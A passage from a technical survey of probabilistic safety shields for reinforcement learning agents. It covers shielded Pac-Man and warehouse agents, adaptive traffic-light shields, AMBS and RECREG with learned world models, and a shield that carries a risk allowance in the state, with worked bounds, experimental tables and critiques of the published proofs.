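Jansen and colleagues compute all risks over ten steps. One reason is that in their examples the agent often eventually fails with probability 1, whatever it does. Over an unlimited horizon, the δ rule would then allow every action, since all are equally risky, and an absolute threshold would block every action. With a longer horizon, errors in the ghost model also add up and the calculation takes longer.

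A fixed horizon also has a computational advantage, because the recursion for minimal risk ends after ten rounds and its result is exact for the model, apart from rounding. With an unlimited horizon, ordinary iteration has to stop at some point, and its result may be too low, as with the interval bounds. Pranger and Könighofer's tool now defaults to methods that control this error.

But a short horizon misses traps that lie beyond it. Suppose Pac-Man is about to enter a dead end twelve cells long, with a ghost close behind. It can keep running for the next ten steps, so the computed risk of entering is 0. A few steps later, the end is within the horizon and the ghost has blocked the way back. Every action now has the same risk, 1, so the δ-shield allows them all.

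Könighofer and colleagues suggest basing the horizon on a feature of the task, such as mission length, expected battery life or the duration of a safety procedure. For example, it makes sense for a drone that needs eight steps to land to look eight steps ahead. In Pac-Man, no such procedure ends the danger after ten steps.

### Scores and captures

Pac-Man earns 10 points per dot, loses a point per step, and gets 500 points for clearing the maze or loses 500 if a ghost catches it. Jansen and colleagues trained an agent for 300 games with and without the shield. These are averages over training:

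| Maze | Ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Score without shield | Score with shield | Win rate without shield | Win rate with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 10 min | −359.6 | 535.3 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 18 min | −195.6 | 253.9 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 61 min | −220.8 | −40.5 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 5 h 32 min | −129.3 | 339.9 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A game ends only when Pac-Man clears the maze or a ghost catches it, so the share of games that end in a violation is one minus the win rate. The shield reduced this share from 96% to 16% with one ghost and from 99% to 93% with three. With four ghosts, virtually every game still ended in capture.

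The shield nevertheless raised the average score with four ghosts by 469 points. Since Pac-Man lost 500 points at the end of nearly every game, it must have earned about 840 points before capture, compared with about 370 without the shield. It survived long enough to collect many more dots. Judged by violation probability, the shield delayed the captures without preventing them, so the larger score gain with four ghosts than with three doesn't mean that it worked better with four.

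Jansen and colleagues explain that, with three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead is not enough to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded. Calculating each ghost's risk separately may also have contributed, because the moves for escaping different ghosts conflict when Pac-Man is surrounded. The experiments don't separate these two possible causes.

The unshielded agent was also a weak baseline. It saw only the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision was imminent, and whether a ghost was one step away. The shield had a model of the ghosts and could plan ten steps ahead, so much of the improvement may come from this extra knowledge. An agent with a better view of the maze would probably gain less from the shield.

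Their second test is a warehouse where a forklift collects packages and must not collide with other forklifts. Here the shield was active only at the crossings nearest the exit, where traffic was heaviest:

| Crossings with a shield | Average score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | −186 | 0.16 |
| 2 | −27.6 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 303 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 420 | 0.71 |

Shielding more than eight crossings had little further effect. This suggests that a small part of the state space can account for most of the benefit, which is useful to anyone who wants to compute probabilities only for the states that refinement left unresolved. But Jansen and colleagues chose the crossings using their knowledge of the warehouse. A refinement loop leaves states unresolved because they are hard to classify, and those may not be the states where most collisions happen. Even with eight crossings shielded, 29% of runs did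 not succeed.

### Loosening δ when progress stalls

A strict shield can keep the agent safe but prevent it from making progress. Pac-Man might circle in a safe corner because every route to the remaining dots carries some risk. If the agent's performance stops improving, Jansen and colleagues lower δ by a small step, which may allow more actions. As soon as the agent makes progress again, δ returns to its old value. The shield already stores the risk of each action in a lookup table, so changing δ requires no new model checking.

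Under the 2020 rule, every positive δ blocks all risky moves when a risk-free move exists. If Pac-Man can circle forever without risk, lowering δ from 0.9 to 0.5 or 0.1 therefore changes nothing. At δ = 0, all the risky moves become available at once, including the fatal ones. Under the 2018 rule, lowering δ from 0.95 to 0.90 in the same state would raise the accepted risk from 5% to 10%.

Loosening also makes the risk limit depend on the agent's behaviour. An agent that makes no progress gets more freedom, even if it has become no safer. Könighofer and colleagues instead suggest tightening the limit if the agent learns behaviour that brings it close to unsafe regions, and relaxing it as the agent becomes more proficient. The 2020 paper also proposes adding the agent's goal to the specification, so that the calculation favours safe routes that lead towards the goal. This requires knowing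 the goal and being able to express it in the model checker's logic.

### A 1% risk, fifty times

The 2018 paper says that all the decisions its shield allows form a policy that meets the safety requirement. The 2020 version qualifies this claim, saying that a sequence of bad choices may violate the requirement with high probability. This problem appeared in the four-move example and gets worse with longer runs.

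Suppose an agent makes 50 decisions. Each time, it can take a detour with no risk or a shortcut with a 1% chance of a violation. With ε = 0.01, an absolute threshold allows the shortcut every time, because the calculation assumes that the agent will take only detours afterwards. An agent that always takes the shortcut has a total risk of

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5%.

A longer horizon would not help, because the risk of a shortcut followed by detours is 1% over any number of steps. An additive threshold of 0.01 gives the same total.

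To keep the total for 50 shortcuts at 1%, the threshold for each step would have to drop to about 0.02%. But then the shield would block every shortcut, even a single one that would have kept the total within 1%.

The ratio of risks blocks all the shortcuts in this example only because the detour is risk-free. Suppose instead that the detour has a 0.1% risk, δ = 0.5 and each calculation covers the rest of the run. At the first decision, the safest policy has a risk of 4.9% and a shortcut followed by detours has 5.7%, so the shortcut is permitted. It remains permitted until only eight decisions are left. An agent that takes every permitted shortcut has a total risk of about 35%, seven times the minimum, although no single decision was more than twice as risky as the best alternative.

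A relative rule can also let an agent move into danger step by step, because it measures each action against the current state. Suppose an agent can leave a tunnel now with a 1% risk or go deeper, where the safest exit carries a 2% risk, then 4%, doubling with each step. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows every step deeper, and after seven steps a violation is certain. An absolute threshold of 5% would stop the agent from going past the 4% exit.

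Jansen and colleagues mention the more conservative option of calculating each action's risk assuming that the agent makes the worst possible choices afterwards. This limits the total risk, but in the original 50-step example, even the first detour would then have a risk of 1 − 0.99⁴⁹, or 38.9%, because 49 shortcuts might follow. A 1% threshold would therefore block both actions, and the agent would deadlock at the start. Reed and Lahijanian's algorithm avoids this by recalculating the worst case each time it removes an action. Without a worst-case calculation or a running total of the risk already taken, limiting the risk of each action does not limit the risk of the whole run.

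### Traffic lights and a cut-off

The Pac-Man model stays fixed once the shield is ready. In *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020) update both the probabilities and the abstraction while the system runs. Their shield can override a traffic-light controller at a road junction. It minimises a long-run average cost, half of which comes from the imbalance between the queues in the two directions and half from a fixed penalty for each override. The shield has no bad states or risk threshold, so it doesn't produce a violation probability, but the paper does show how to assign probabilities to abstract states that refinement may later split.

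A state consists of the number of cars waiting on each of four roads and the controller's current command. Since a queue can be arbitrarily long, Pranger and colleagues set a cut-off for each road and treat longer queues as exactly that long. With a cut-off of 3, the value 3 means "three or more".

To find the probability of moving from state s to abstract state t, they add up the probabilities of all concrete states that the cut-off turns into t:

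P′(s, a, t) = Σ P(s, a, u), for all u that become t.

Suppose three cars are waiting, and the next queue length is 2 with probability 0.2, 3 with probability 0.5 and 4 with probability 0.3. In the abstract model, the queue moves to 2 with probability 0.2 and stays at "three or more" with probability 0.8. These probabilities are correct for a queue of exactly three cars.

The model is only approximate for queues longer than three. The abstract state "three or more" gets all its outgoing probabilities from the member with exactly three cars, which amounts to assuming a distribution with all its weight on the shortest queue. If at most one car leaves at a time, a queue of twelve cannot shrink to two in one step, but the model gives this a probability of 0.2. Under the same assumption, an interval abstraction would use a range from 0 to 0.2.

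The cost has the same flaw. If twelve cars wait on the north road and three on the east road, the model records three on each and therefore no imbalance. This probably explains why shields with a higher penalty for overriding intervened little at first. Pranger and colleagues found that they had to raise the cut-offs several times before intervening was worthwhile for such a shield.

### Updating the model

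The shield's program estimates transition probabilities from weighted counts. After each observed step, it multiplies all the counts for that state and action by a discount factor and adds 1 to the count of the outcome that occurred. In one example, 162 possible outcomes each start with a count of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. One observation raises the estimated probability of the observed outcome from 0.6% to 1.3%.

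Discounting lets the model follow changes in traffic, but it also gives older observations very little weight. In the experiments the factor was 0.3, so the latest observation has weight 1, the one before it 0.3, the one before that 0.09, and so on. These weights add up to at most about 1.43, so after many visits to the same state, the latest outcome gets an estimated probability of at least 70%, however rare it is. Pranger and colleagues saw only minor differences in waiting times when they tried other factors, but estimates this sensitive to the latest outcome would be a serious problem for a violation probability. The estimate for an event with a 1% chance would usually be near 0, but would rise to 70% or more just after the event occurred.

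The program rebuilds the abstract model and the shield every 500 one-second time steps, after an initial period of 1,000 steps. If a queue has exceeded its cut-off since the last rebuild, the program raises the cut-off and never lowers it again. The stated rule is to raise it to the longest queue observed, but in the published results no cut-off rises by more than one car per rebuild. Either the queues happened to grow that slowly, or the program raises each cut-off by only one car at a time. In one run, the cut-offs started at 3 on every road and reached 8, 7, 11 and 4 after 4,500 steps.

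The shields worked well for their purpose. In a simulation of one junction, traffic shifted after 500 seconds until 65% of all cars were arriving on the east–west road. The unshielded controller kept switching the lights every 20 seconds, and long queues built up. All the shields eventually reduced total waiting time by orders of magnitude. They had the same effect at six junctions in a simulated part of Helsinki, after a blocked highway had sent cars onto smaller roads.

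Using probabilities also made the shields much faster to compute. An earlier method, which treated the controller as an adversary, took 632 seconds with a cut-off of 9 on every road. The new method assigns probabilities to the controller's commands. It took 0.16 seconds and achieved the same performance.

These results don't carry over easily to a risk threshold. Merging rarely visited states is reasonable when the aim is a low average cost, because an error in a state that occurs once in a thousand steps has little effect on the average. But a violation probability may depend almost entirely on such states. Suppose a queue of 20 cars blocks the previous junction and counts as a violation. With a cut-off of 3, the abstract model treats every queue of three or more as a queue of three, which is not a violation, so the computed risk would be 0 everywhere. The next rebuild would raise the cut-off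 only after longer queues had formed, and by then one of them might already have reached 20.

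## Simulated futures from a learned model: approximate model-based shielding and RECREG

All the probabilistic shields described so far start from a list of states and the transitions between them. An agent that sees only camera images has no such list, but it can learn a model that predicts what comes next. A shield can then use the model to simulate many possible futures and count how many contain a violation.

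*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) introduced this approach, AMBS, for Atari games. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) extended it to simulated robots. AMBS estimates a violation probability for every decision and compares it with a threshold. It has no refinement loop and does not prove that any state is safe.

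### Simulating before acting

AMBS uses DreamerV3, which learns a world model. The model's neural networks compress the agent's observations into a list of numbers and predict how that list will change after each action. Goodall and Belardinelli add a network that predicts violations and train it on real states labeled safe or unsafe.

The agent's own policy learns to earn rewards, and a separate fallback policy learns to avoid violations. Before each action, the shield does the following:

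- Simulate m futures that begin with the proposed action and continue with the agent's own policy.
- Count the futures that contain a violation.
- If their share exceeds the threshold, let the fallback policy act instead.

The resulting estimate is not the minimal risk, because the simulated futures don't follow the safest policy. Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall but could safely wait ten more steps before braking. The minimal risk is 0, but if the robot's policy has not yet learned to brake, most simulated futures end in a crash and the shield intervenes at once. The check also doesn't cover the fallback policy, so safety after an override depends on how well that policy has learned its task.

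In the 2024 experiments, Goodall and Belardinelli set the risk threshold to 10% over 30 steps and subtracted a margin of 9 percentage points for errors in the estimate. With 512 futures per decision, the shield therefore accepts an action if at most five of them contain a violation.

The simulation stops after 15 steps. To account for later violations, the program adds the output of a safety critic, a network that predicts their expected cost. One immediate violation has a cost of 10, and the program counts a future as unsafe if the total reaches about 9.2. A future with no violation in the first 15 steps and a 60% chance of exactly one afterwards has an expected cost of at most 6, so it counts as safe. The program also uses the lower of two critics' predictions, which makes it more likely to count a dangerous future as safe.

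### How many futures one verdict needs

Let p be the probability that a simulated future contains a violation, and let p̂ be the fraction of m sampled futures that contain one. Let ε be the maximum allowed error in p̂, and δ the maximum allowed probability that the error exceeds ε. Neither ε nor δ is a risk threshold here.

Let X be 1 if a future contains a violation and 0 otherwise. For any λ > 0, Markov's inequality gives

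P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−λmε) · (E[e^(λ(X − p))])ᵐ.

Since X lies between 0 and 1, the expectation is at most e^(λ²/8), a result called Hoeffding's lemma. The right-hand side is then at most e^(−λmε + mλ²/8), which is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2mε²). The same bound holds for errors in the other direction, so

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2mε²).

This is at most δ if

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of one percentage point at 99% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.01. The formula gives 5.30/0.0002, or about 26,500 simulated futures for a single estimate.

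A run of 1,000 steps needs 1,000 verdicts. For all of them to hold with 99% confidence, each can have an error probability of at most 0.00001, which takes about 61,000 futures per verdict. At 30 steps per future, that is 1.8 billion simulated steps for one run. The number of verdicts affects the futures needed per verdict much less than the precision does, because it enters only through a logarithm. Even a million verdicts, as many as in a typical training run in the 2024 experiments, would need only about 95,600 futures each.

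With 512 futures, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 7.2 percentage points at 99% confidence. The one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound puts the risk below about 2.5% if there are five violations in 512 futures. An action with a 2% risk still has about a 6% chance of producing five or fewer violations and wrongly passing the test. If the agent waits in the same place and proposes the action 20 times, the shield draws a fresh sample each time, and the action has about a 70% chance of passing at least once.

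A shield that accepts an action only when no simulated future contains a violation needs far fewer samples. If none of 459 futures contains one, that is enough to show that the risk is below 1% with 99% confidence. However, this shield would block an action with a 0.5% risk about 90% of the time, even though that risk is within the limit.

### Errors in the learned model

Simulating more futures brings p̂ closer to p, but p is the risk in the learned model. Suppose a vehicle has a 1% chance of leaving the road at each step, but the model has learned 0.5%. Over 30 steps the true risk is 26%, but the share of simulated futures in which the vehicle leaves the road approaches 14% as the shield draws more of them.

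We can bound this error using the total variation distance between the true and learned distributions over the next state, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. Suppose this distance is at most α in every state, and that the real system and the model start from the same state and share as much randomness as possible. While they are in the same state, they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − α. The probability that they separate within n steps is therefore at most nα, so the two risks differ by at most nα.

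Goodall and Belardinelli state their 2024 theorem using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions. They assume that it is at most ε²/(2n²) in every state. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is then at most ε/(2n), so the model error is at most ε/2. Sampling has to account for the other half, which requires

m ≥ 2 ln(2/δ) / ε².

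This formula requires about 106,000 futures for ε = δ = 0.01, and about 1,310 for the 2024 settings, where ε = 0.09. The 2024 experiments used 512, which is enough under the formula for a perfect model but not under this one.

The 2023 version of the theorem allows a total variation distance of up to ε/n with the same number of futures, which is too large. If the real system has a violation probability of ε/n at each step and the model has none, the model error over n steps is almost ε, and sampling error can bring the total to almost 1.5ε. Halving the permitted distance keeps the total error within ε.

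The assumption about the model is demanding. With ε = 0.09 and 30 steps, the learned probability of any next event must be within 0.15 percentage points of the true probability, in every state. If the agent sees only images, the list of numbers must also capture everything relevant from its past observations. DreamerV3's training reduces the divergence between the model's predictions and what it infers after the next image arrives, but only on average over the data collected.

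Goodall and Belardinelli call the assumption quite strong and suggest that it may need to hold only in safety-relevant states. Those could be the hardest states to learn, though, because a working shield keeps the agent away from many of them.

### Violations during robot training

The 2024 experiments use Safety Gym, a benchmark in which a simulated vehicle drives to a series of goals while avoiding hazardous areas. The agent receives 64 × 64 pixel camera images. In PointGoal2, the area is larger and the vehicle must also avoid vases.

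The comparison agent uses the same kind of world model but no shield. Its training adjusts a penalty for violations as learning proceeds. The results below are averages over five runs, and the violations are totals for the whole of training:

| Task | Frames | Violations with AMBS | Violations with penalty only | Return with AMBS | Return with penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1 million | 9,354 | 24,996 | 17.32 | 19.15 |
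| PointGoal2 | 1.5 million | 29,720 | 52,157 | 10.64 | 15.78 |
| CarGoal1 | 1 million | 11,423 | 28,639 | 8.87 | 11.23 |

AMBS reduced violations by 43% to 63%, but about nine per 1,000 frames (usually one episode) remained in PointGoal1 and about 20 in PointGoal2. Some of these were probably unavoidable, since the world model and the fallback policy both start untrained, which makes the first verdicts close to guesses.

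The reduction also isn't due to the shield alone, because Goodall and Belardinelli trained the agent's policy for safety as well. They did so because returns varied widely with the original version of AMBS. They suspect that the agent and the shield were repeatedly counteracting each other, as when the agent heads for a goal through a hazard, the fallback policy brakes, and the agent sets off again. The version in the table subtracts predicted violation costs from the reward. It had the fewest violations of the three variants they tried, but it appeared to diverge over 10 million frames, while the two more elaborate variants stayed stable.

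### A safety rule with a memory

AMBS checks each state separately, so it can enforce a rule such as "never enter a hazard". Other rules depend on what happened earlier. In the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers, a rule might require the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking one up. A submarine ten steps below the surface can do this in time if it has 20 steps left but not if it has five, so its position alone doesn't determine whether it is safe.

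*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) handles such rules with a finite automaton, a small machine that reads each state's labels and stores the information the rule depends on. For the submarine, the automaton counts the steps since the pickup, returns to its starting point when the submarine surfaces, and moves to a bad state when time runs out.

They then combine the automaton with the environment's MDP. Each state of this product is a pair (s, q), where s is the environment's state and q is the automaton's. After an action, s changes as before and the automaton updates q from the labels of the new state. The probability of breaking the rule is the probability of reaching a pair with a bad q, so the usual calculations apply. The product is a larger model than the original MDP. For example, a rule with 22 automaton states turns the 225 positions of one test grid into 4,950 pairs.

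RECREG also changes what the shield simulates. It estimates the probability of a violation if the agent takes the proposed action and the fallback policy makes every later decision. The robot driving towards the wall can therefore continue until it has to brake.

The fallback policy learns from a penalty for violations, with no discount for later ones. Discounting would distort its choices. With a discount of 1% per step, a certain violation 100 steps away would count only 0.37 times as much as an immediate one, so the policy would choose it over a 40% chance of a violation now.

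### Limits that add up

RECREG gives each step t its own risk limit εₜ, and these limits add up to at most ε. From here on, ε is again a limit on risk, now for the whole run.

Write b(s) for the violation probability from state s if the fallback policy makes every decision, and b(s, a) for the same probability if the agent takes action a first. Set b to 1 once a violation has occurred. The shield allows an action at step t if b(s, a) is below εₜ, and otherwise the fallback policy acts. If that policy stays the same throughout the run, then

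P(violation) ≤ b(s₀) + Σ εₜ,

where s₀ is the starting state. The proof follows the expected value of b from one step to the next:

- When the fallback policy acts in s, the expected value of b at the next state is b(s), so it doesn't change.
- When the shield allows an action, the expected value at the next state is b(s, a), which is below εₜ and therefore below b(s) + εₜ.

Each step thus raises the expected value of b by at most εₜ. After T steps, the expected value is at most b(s₀) plus the sum of the limits εₜ so far. Every run with a violation has b = 1 at that point, so the probability of a violation by then cannot exceed the expected value of b. This holds for every T and any policy.

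RECREG's theorem omits b(s₀) from its bound. It assumes that b(s₀) is below ε and concludes that the total risk is at most ε, but its proof doesn't count the fallback policy's risk before the first allowed action. Suppose ε is 1%, the run has 50 steps, and each step has a limit of 0.02%. The agent's first proposal is too dangerous, so the fallback policy acts, with a 0.9% risk. If the agent survives, it takes a risk of just under 0.02% at each of the remaining 49 steps. The total risk is almost 1.9%.

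In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) avoid this gap by starting every run in a region where the fallback policy is certain to stay safe. b(s₀) is 0 there, so the limits alone bound the total. They also replace simulation with a formula for prediction uncertainty, because sampling takes too much computation when the required safety level is high.

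Separate limits for each step have the same drawback as the lower threshold in the example of the 50 shortcuts. With ε = 0.01 and 50 equal steps, each step has a limit of 0.0002, so the shield blocks even a single 1% shortcut. If the agent takes no risk for 49 steps, the limit for the remaining step is still 0.0002.

For runs of unlimited length, the limits must shrink over time. For RECREG, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest εₜ = 6ε/(π²(t + 1)²), whose sum over all steps is exactly ε. With ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.6% at the first step, 0.006% at the tenth and 0.0002% at the fiftieth. This schedule suits an agent for which risk is worth taking only at the start.

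Small limits also require many more samples. Estimating a risk to within 0.0001, half of the 0.0002 limit, takes about 265 million simulated futures per verdict at 99% confidence. Accepting only when none of the sampled futures contains a violation reduces this to about 23,000.

A shield with a proved safe region could use the allowance more efficiently. In that region, the fallback policy has no risk, and a proved action keeps the risk at zero, so the expected value of b doesn't rise. Only unproved actions need a share of ε. If the shield permits at most ten of them in a run, each can have a limit of 0.1% instead of 0.02%. This requires a true upper bound on b(s, a), not just an estimate. The fallback policy doesn't have to keep control until the system is back in the safe region, as it does in the excursions under interval bounds.

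Goodall and Belardinelli also consider equal limits too conservative in practice. They carry the remaining allowance forward and subtract only the immediate risk of each action. The proof for fixed limits doesn't cover this rule. Suppose the allowance is 1%, and an action leads with equal probability to a state where the fallback policy has a 2% risk or to one where it has none. Taking the action and then following the fallback policy has a 1% risk. But in the second state, the agent still has its full 1% allowance, so the total risk can reach 1.5%.

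### Exact, model-based and model-free checks

RECREG has three modes, which differ in how they determine b(s, a).

The exact mode requires the true transition probabilities, which leaves only the rewards to be learned. A probabilistic model checker computes the fallback policy and all the risks before training, so the bound applies from the first step.

The model-based mode estimates transition probabilities by counting the outcomes of each action. It then calculates the risk over a finite horizon, either exactly for the learned model or by simulation. The guarantee requires enough visits to every state-action pair and holds only with a stated confidence. The guarantee lets the learned model differ from the real system by as much as the 2023 theorem allows, so the simulated version needs the same correction.

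The proof requires very many visits even in the smallest test, Media Streaming, where an agent manages a data buffer with 20 possible states by choosing between two download speeds. With the published settings, the proof's formula requires about 5.4 billion visits to each of the 40 pairs of state and speed, which would take more than five years at the reported 1,300 steps per second. The formula overstates the need because it allows for jumps between any two states, which a buffer never makes, but the experiments took only minutes to hours.

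The model-free mode builds no model. It keeps a table of risks for each number of remaining steps and updates it after every real step. If f(s′) is the fallback policy's action in the next state s′, the risk within h steps is

r(s, a, h) = E[max(c, r(s′, f(s′), h − 1))],

where c is 1 if the step causes a violation and 0 otherwise, and the risk with no steps left is 0. Each update moves the table entry towards the observed value of the right-hand side. The table converges to the correct risks if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. This guarantee covers the limit of training and not any particular moment before it. It also conflicts with the shield's purpose, because the agent never carries out the actions that the shield blocks.

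Both learned modes assume that if an action's risk over an unlimited run reaches the limit, its risk within the finite horizon does too. This is reasonable for a car that can no longer stop before an obstacle, since the crash comes soon, but it fails when small risks accumulate over time.

In Media Streaming, for example, a packet leaves the buffer with probability 0.7 at each step, and the fast setting adds one with probability 0.9. If these events are independent and the buffer starts four packets from empty, it runs empty within 40 steps about 0.4% of the time when the fast setting is always used. The check covers only the next five steps, in which the risk is about 0.009%. If the permitted total of 4% is divided equally among the 40 steps, the limit for each step is 0.1%, so the shield would accept a 40-step risk four times that limit.

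### Results with known and learned risks

Goodall and Belardinelli tested all three modes in small environments. The table shows the share of episodes without a violation, with the average return in brackets. The figures come from the last 100 training episodes of each of ten runs, so they leave out violations from earlier in training.

| Environment | Required | Exact | Model-based | Model-free |
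|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media Streaming | 96% | 95.1% (−21.4) | 98.5% (−22.9) | 96.1% (−21.7) |
| Bridge Crossing | 95% | 100% (1.00) | 99.8% (1.00) | 99.8% (1.00) |
| Mini Pacman | 99% | 99.7% (0.995) | 98.4% (0.063) | 89.4% (0.912) |

Mini Pacman has one ghost, one piece of food and 8,124 states. With the true probabilities, the agent nearly always got the food and escaped the ghost. The model-based agent was almost as safe but rarely got the food. The model-free agent usually got it, but the ghost caught it in more than 10% of episodes, although the limit was 1%. Ordinary Q-learning with a fixed penalty for violations was about as safe as the model-free agent, avoiding violations in 88.3% of episodes. Behaviour under the same threshold therefore varied greatly with the accuracy of the shield's risk estimates.

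In Media Streaming, 4.9% of episodes in the exact mode had a violation. This is slightly more than the permitted 4%, but the excess is no larger than the standard error. Each use of the fast setting carries a one-point penalty. The exact mode used the fast setting about 1.5 fewer times per episode than the model-based mode, but its violation rate was 3.4 percentage points higher.

The results for a larger grid are harder to judge because the paper gives two requirements, 99% in the results table and 97.5% in the list of settings. Under its three rules, the model-free mode was safe in 97.8% to 98.0% of episodes, which meets only the 97.5% requirement.

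Simulation was also slower than exact calculation. In Mini Pacman, the model-based mode ran at about 250 steps per second when it calculated risks exactly from the learned model, and at 27 when it simulated 10,000 futures per decision. The theorem would require about 79 million futures for the chosen error and confidence. If the time grows in proportion to the number of futures, each step would take nearly five minutes.

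For tasks with images, Goodall and Belardinelli combined RECREG with DreamerV3. In Seaquest, the first rule forbids surfacing without a diver, running out of oxygen and being hit by enemies, while the second is the 30-step deadline. These are averages over five runs:

| Method | Score, first rule | Violations per 10,000 steps | Score, deadline | Violations per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
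| DreamerV3 alone | 2,440 | 5.3 | 2,440 | 17.9 |
| Adaptive penalty | 706 | 9.8 | 580 | 1.9 |
| AMBS | 2,350 | 4.2 | 2,480 | 2.0 |
| RECREG | 3,140 | 4.4 | 2,700 | 2.5 |

Under the first rule, shielding made little difference to safety, since a good player avoids most of these violations anyway. Meeting the deadline does not help a player in the game, and under that rule both shields reduced violations by more than 85%.

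In these experiments, AMBS and RECREG both used 512 futures and a limit of 1% per decision, and differed mainly in whether the simulated futures continued with the agent's policy or the fallback policy. RECREG had the higher average score under both rules, as expected of a more permissive shield, but with only five runs the difference under the deadline is well within the statistical error. In Safety Gym, the two methods performed almost identically. In PointGoal1, AMBS had 3.8 violations per 1,000 steps and RECREG had 5.0, compared with 56 for DreamerV3 alone. Their returns were also lower, at about 17 instead of 22.

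RECREG's bound on the total risk is uninformative for these runs because it exceeds 1, and no probability can be higher than 1. A limit of 1% per step adds up to 10 over the 1,000 steps of a Safety Gym episode and to 270 over the 27,000 steps of a full Seaquest episode.

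## Risk carried in the state: a shield that lets the agent choose where to spend its allowance

Under RECREG's fixed limits, the agent loses any allowance it doesn't use, and Goodall and Belardinelli's proof doesn't cover the version that carries unused allowance forward. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) had already shown how to carry it forward with a proved limit on risk over the whole run. Its shield makes the remaining allowance part of the state, and at each step the agent decides how to divide it among the possible next states.

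The method assumes an exact model of everything relevant to safety and has no refinement loop. It provides a way to turn upper bounds on the risk of individual states into a limit on the total risk.

### Dividing the allowance

A state of the extended model is a pair (s, q), where s is the ordinary state and q is the allowance, the largest violation probability the agent may still incur from s. A run starts at (s₀, ε), where ε is the limit for the whole run. The function β gives an upper bound β(s) on the minimal risk from s.

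When the agent takes action a, it also assigns an allowance q(s′) to every possible next state s′. The shield accepts the choice if

Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q(s′) ≤ q, and q(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every s′.

The allowances the agent gives to the next states can't exceed its current allowance on average. Each next state must also get at least its minimal risk, which is the risk of following the safest policy from there. A bad state has a minimal risk of 1, so its allowance is always 1.

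For example, an agent with an allowance of 5% considers an action that leads to state A with probability 0.8 and to state B with probability 0.2. The bounds are β(A) = 1% and β(B) = 10%. The action needs at least 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%, so the shield permits it, and the agent has 2.2 points to spare. It could divide them in any of these ways:

| Division | Allowance in A | Allowance in B | Average |
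|---|---|---|---|
| Everything spare to A | 3.75% | 10% | 5% |
| Everything spare to B | 1% | 21% | 5% |
| The same extra amount in both | 3.2% | 12.2% | 5% |

B can receive 21% because the agent reaches it only one time in five. An agent that expects a rewarding but risky opportunity after B would choose this division. It cannot keep 5% in both states, because B needs at least 10%. An absolute threshold of 5% would allow the action and then deadlock in B. The shield of Brorholt and colleagues, which keeps no record of past risk, needs a separate rule for states like B.

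The agent may also choose between actions at random. With an allowance of 2%, it can't take this action, which needs 2.8%, with certainty. But if another action needs only 1%, the agent can take the riskier one with a probability of up to 5/9, because 5/9 × 2.8% + 4/9 × 1% = 2%.

In the example of the 50 shortcuts, each with a 1% chance of a violation, an agent with a total limit of 1% can now take one shortcut whenever it likes. That risk uses the entire allowance (0.01 × 1), so the agent can only take detours afterwards. With a limit of 5%, the first shortcut leaves (5% − 1%)/0.99, or 4.04%. The agent can take five shortcuts in all, then use the remaining 0.1% to take a sixth with a probability of about 10%.

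The division rule also prevents the overrun in the example where RECREG's carried-forward allowance let a total of 1% grow to 1.5%. The risky state needs 2% and is reached half the time, which uses the whole 1%, so the other state gets nothing.

### Why the total stays within the limit

Write qₜ for the allowance at step t, and keep it at 1 once a violation has occurred. As with RECREG's limits, the proof follows an expected value:

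- At the start, q₀ = ε.
- Before a violation, the division rule keeps the average of the next allowance at or below the current one, whichever permitted choice the agent makes.
- After a violation, the allowance doesn't change.

The expected value of qₜ is therefore at most ε at every step. Every run with a violation by step T has q_T = 1, and no allowance is negative, so

P(violation by step T) ≤ E[q_T] ≤ ε.

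This holds for every T, and so for runs of unlimited length. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues state the theorem for policies that depend only on the current state and allowance. The argument above also covers policies that depend on the whole history of the run. Even a policy designed to cause violations can't exceed ε.

### Upper bounds from interval iteration

Ordinary iteration approaches the minimal risk from below. Interval iteration adds a second sequence that starts at 1 and decreases, and stops when the two sequences are close enough in every state.

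If a state's safest action leads to a violation with probability 0.02, back to the same state with probability 0.5 and to safety otherwise, the true risk is 0.02/0.5, or 4%. After eight rounds, the rising sequence has reached 3.98% and the falling one 4.38%. The program must first find the states where the agent can wait safely forever and set their values to 0. Otherwise the falling sequence would stay at 1 there, because waiting leads back to a state with value 1.

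The shield uses the upper value, 4.38%. Its excess over the true minimal risk can't break the limit, because the proof doesn't use the true minimal risk. The bounds ensure that the agent always has a permitted choice if they pass the test already used for interval abstractions, in which one more round of the recursion doesn't raise β in any state. Some action then keeps the average of β(s′) at or below β(s), so an agent with an allowance of at least β(s) can take that action and give each next state an allowance of exactly β(s′).

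If the bound for the starting state exceeds ε, the shield can't start, even if the true minimal risk is low enough.

### How much reward the shield gives up

With exact minimal risks, the shield excludes no policy that meets the limit, so the best such policy remains available. To follow one of these policies, the agent can set each next state's allowance to the policy's probability of a violation from that state. These probabilities average out to the probability at the current state, and none is below the minimal risk, so the shield accepts every division.

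That policy may have to depend on how much risk the agent has already taken. Rewards usually count for less the later they come, but a violation counts in full whenever it happens, so a policy based only on the current state may not be optimal. In the extended model, the allowance provides the needed information about past risk.

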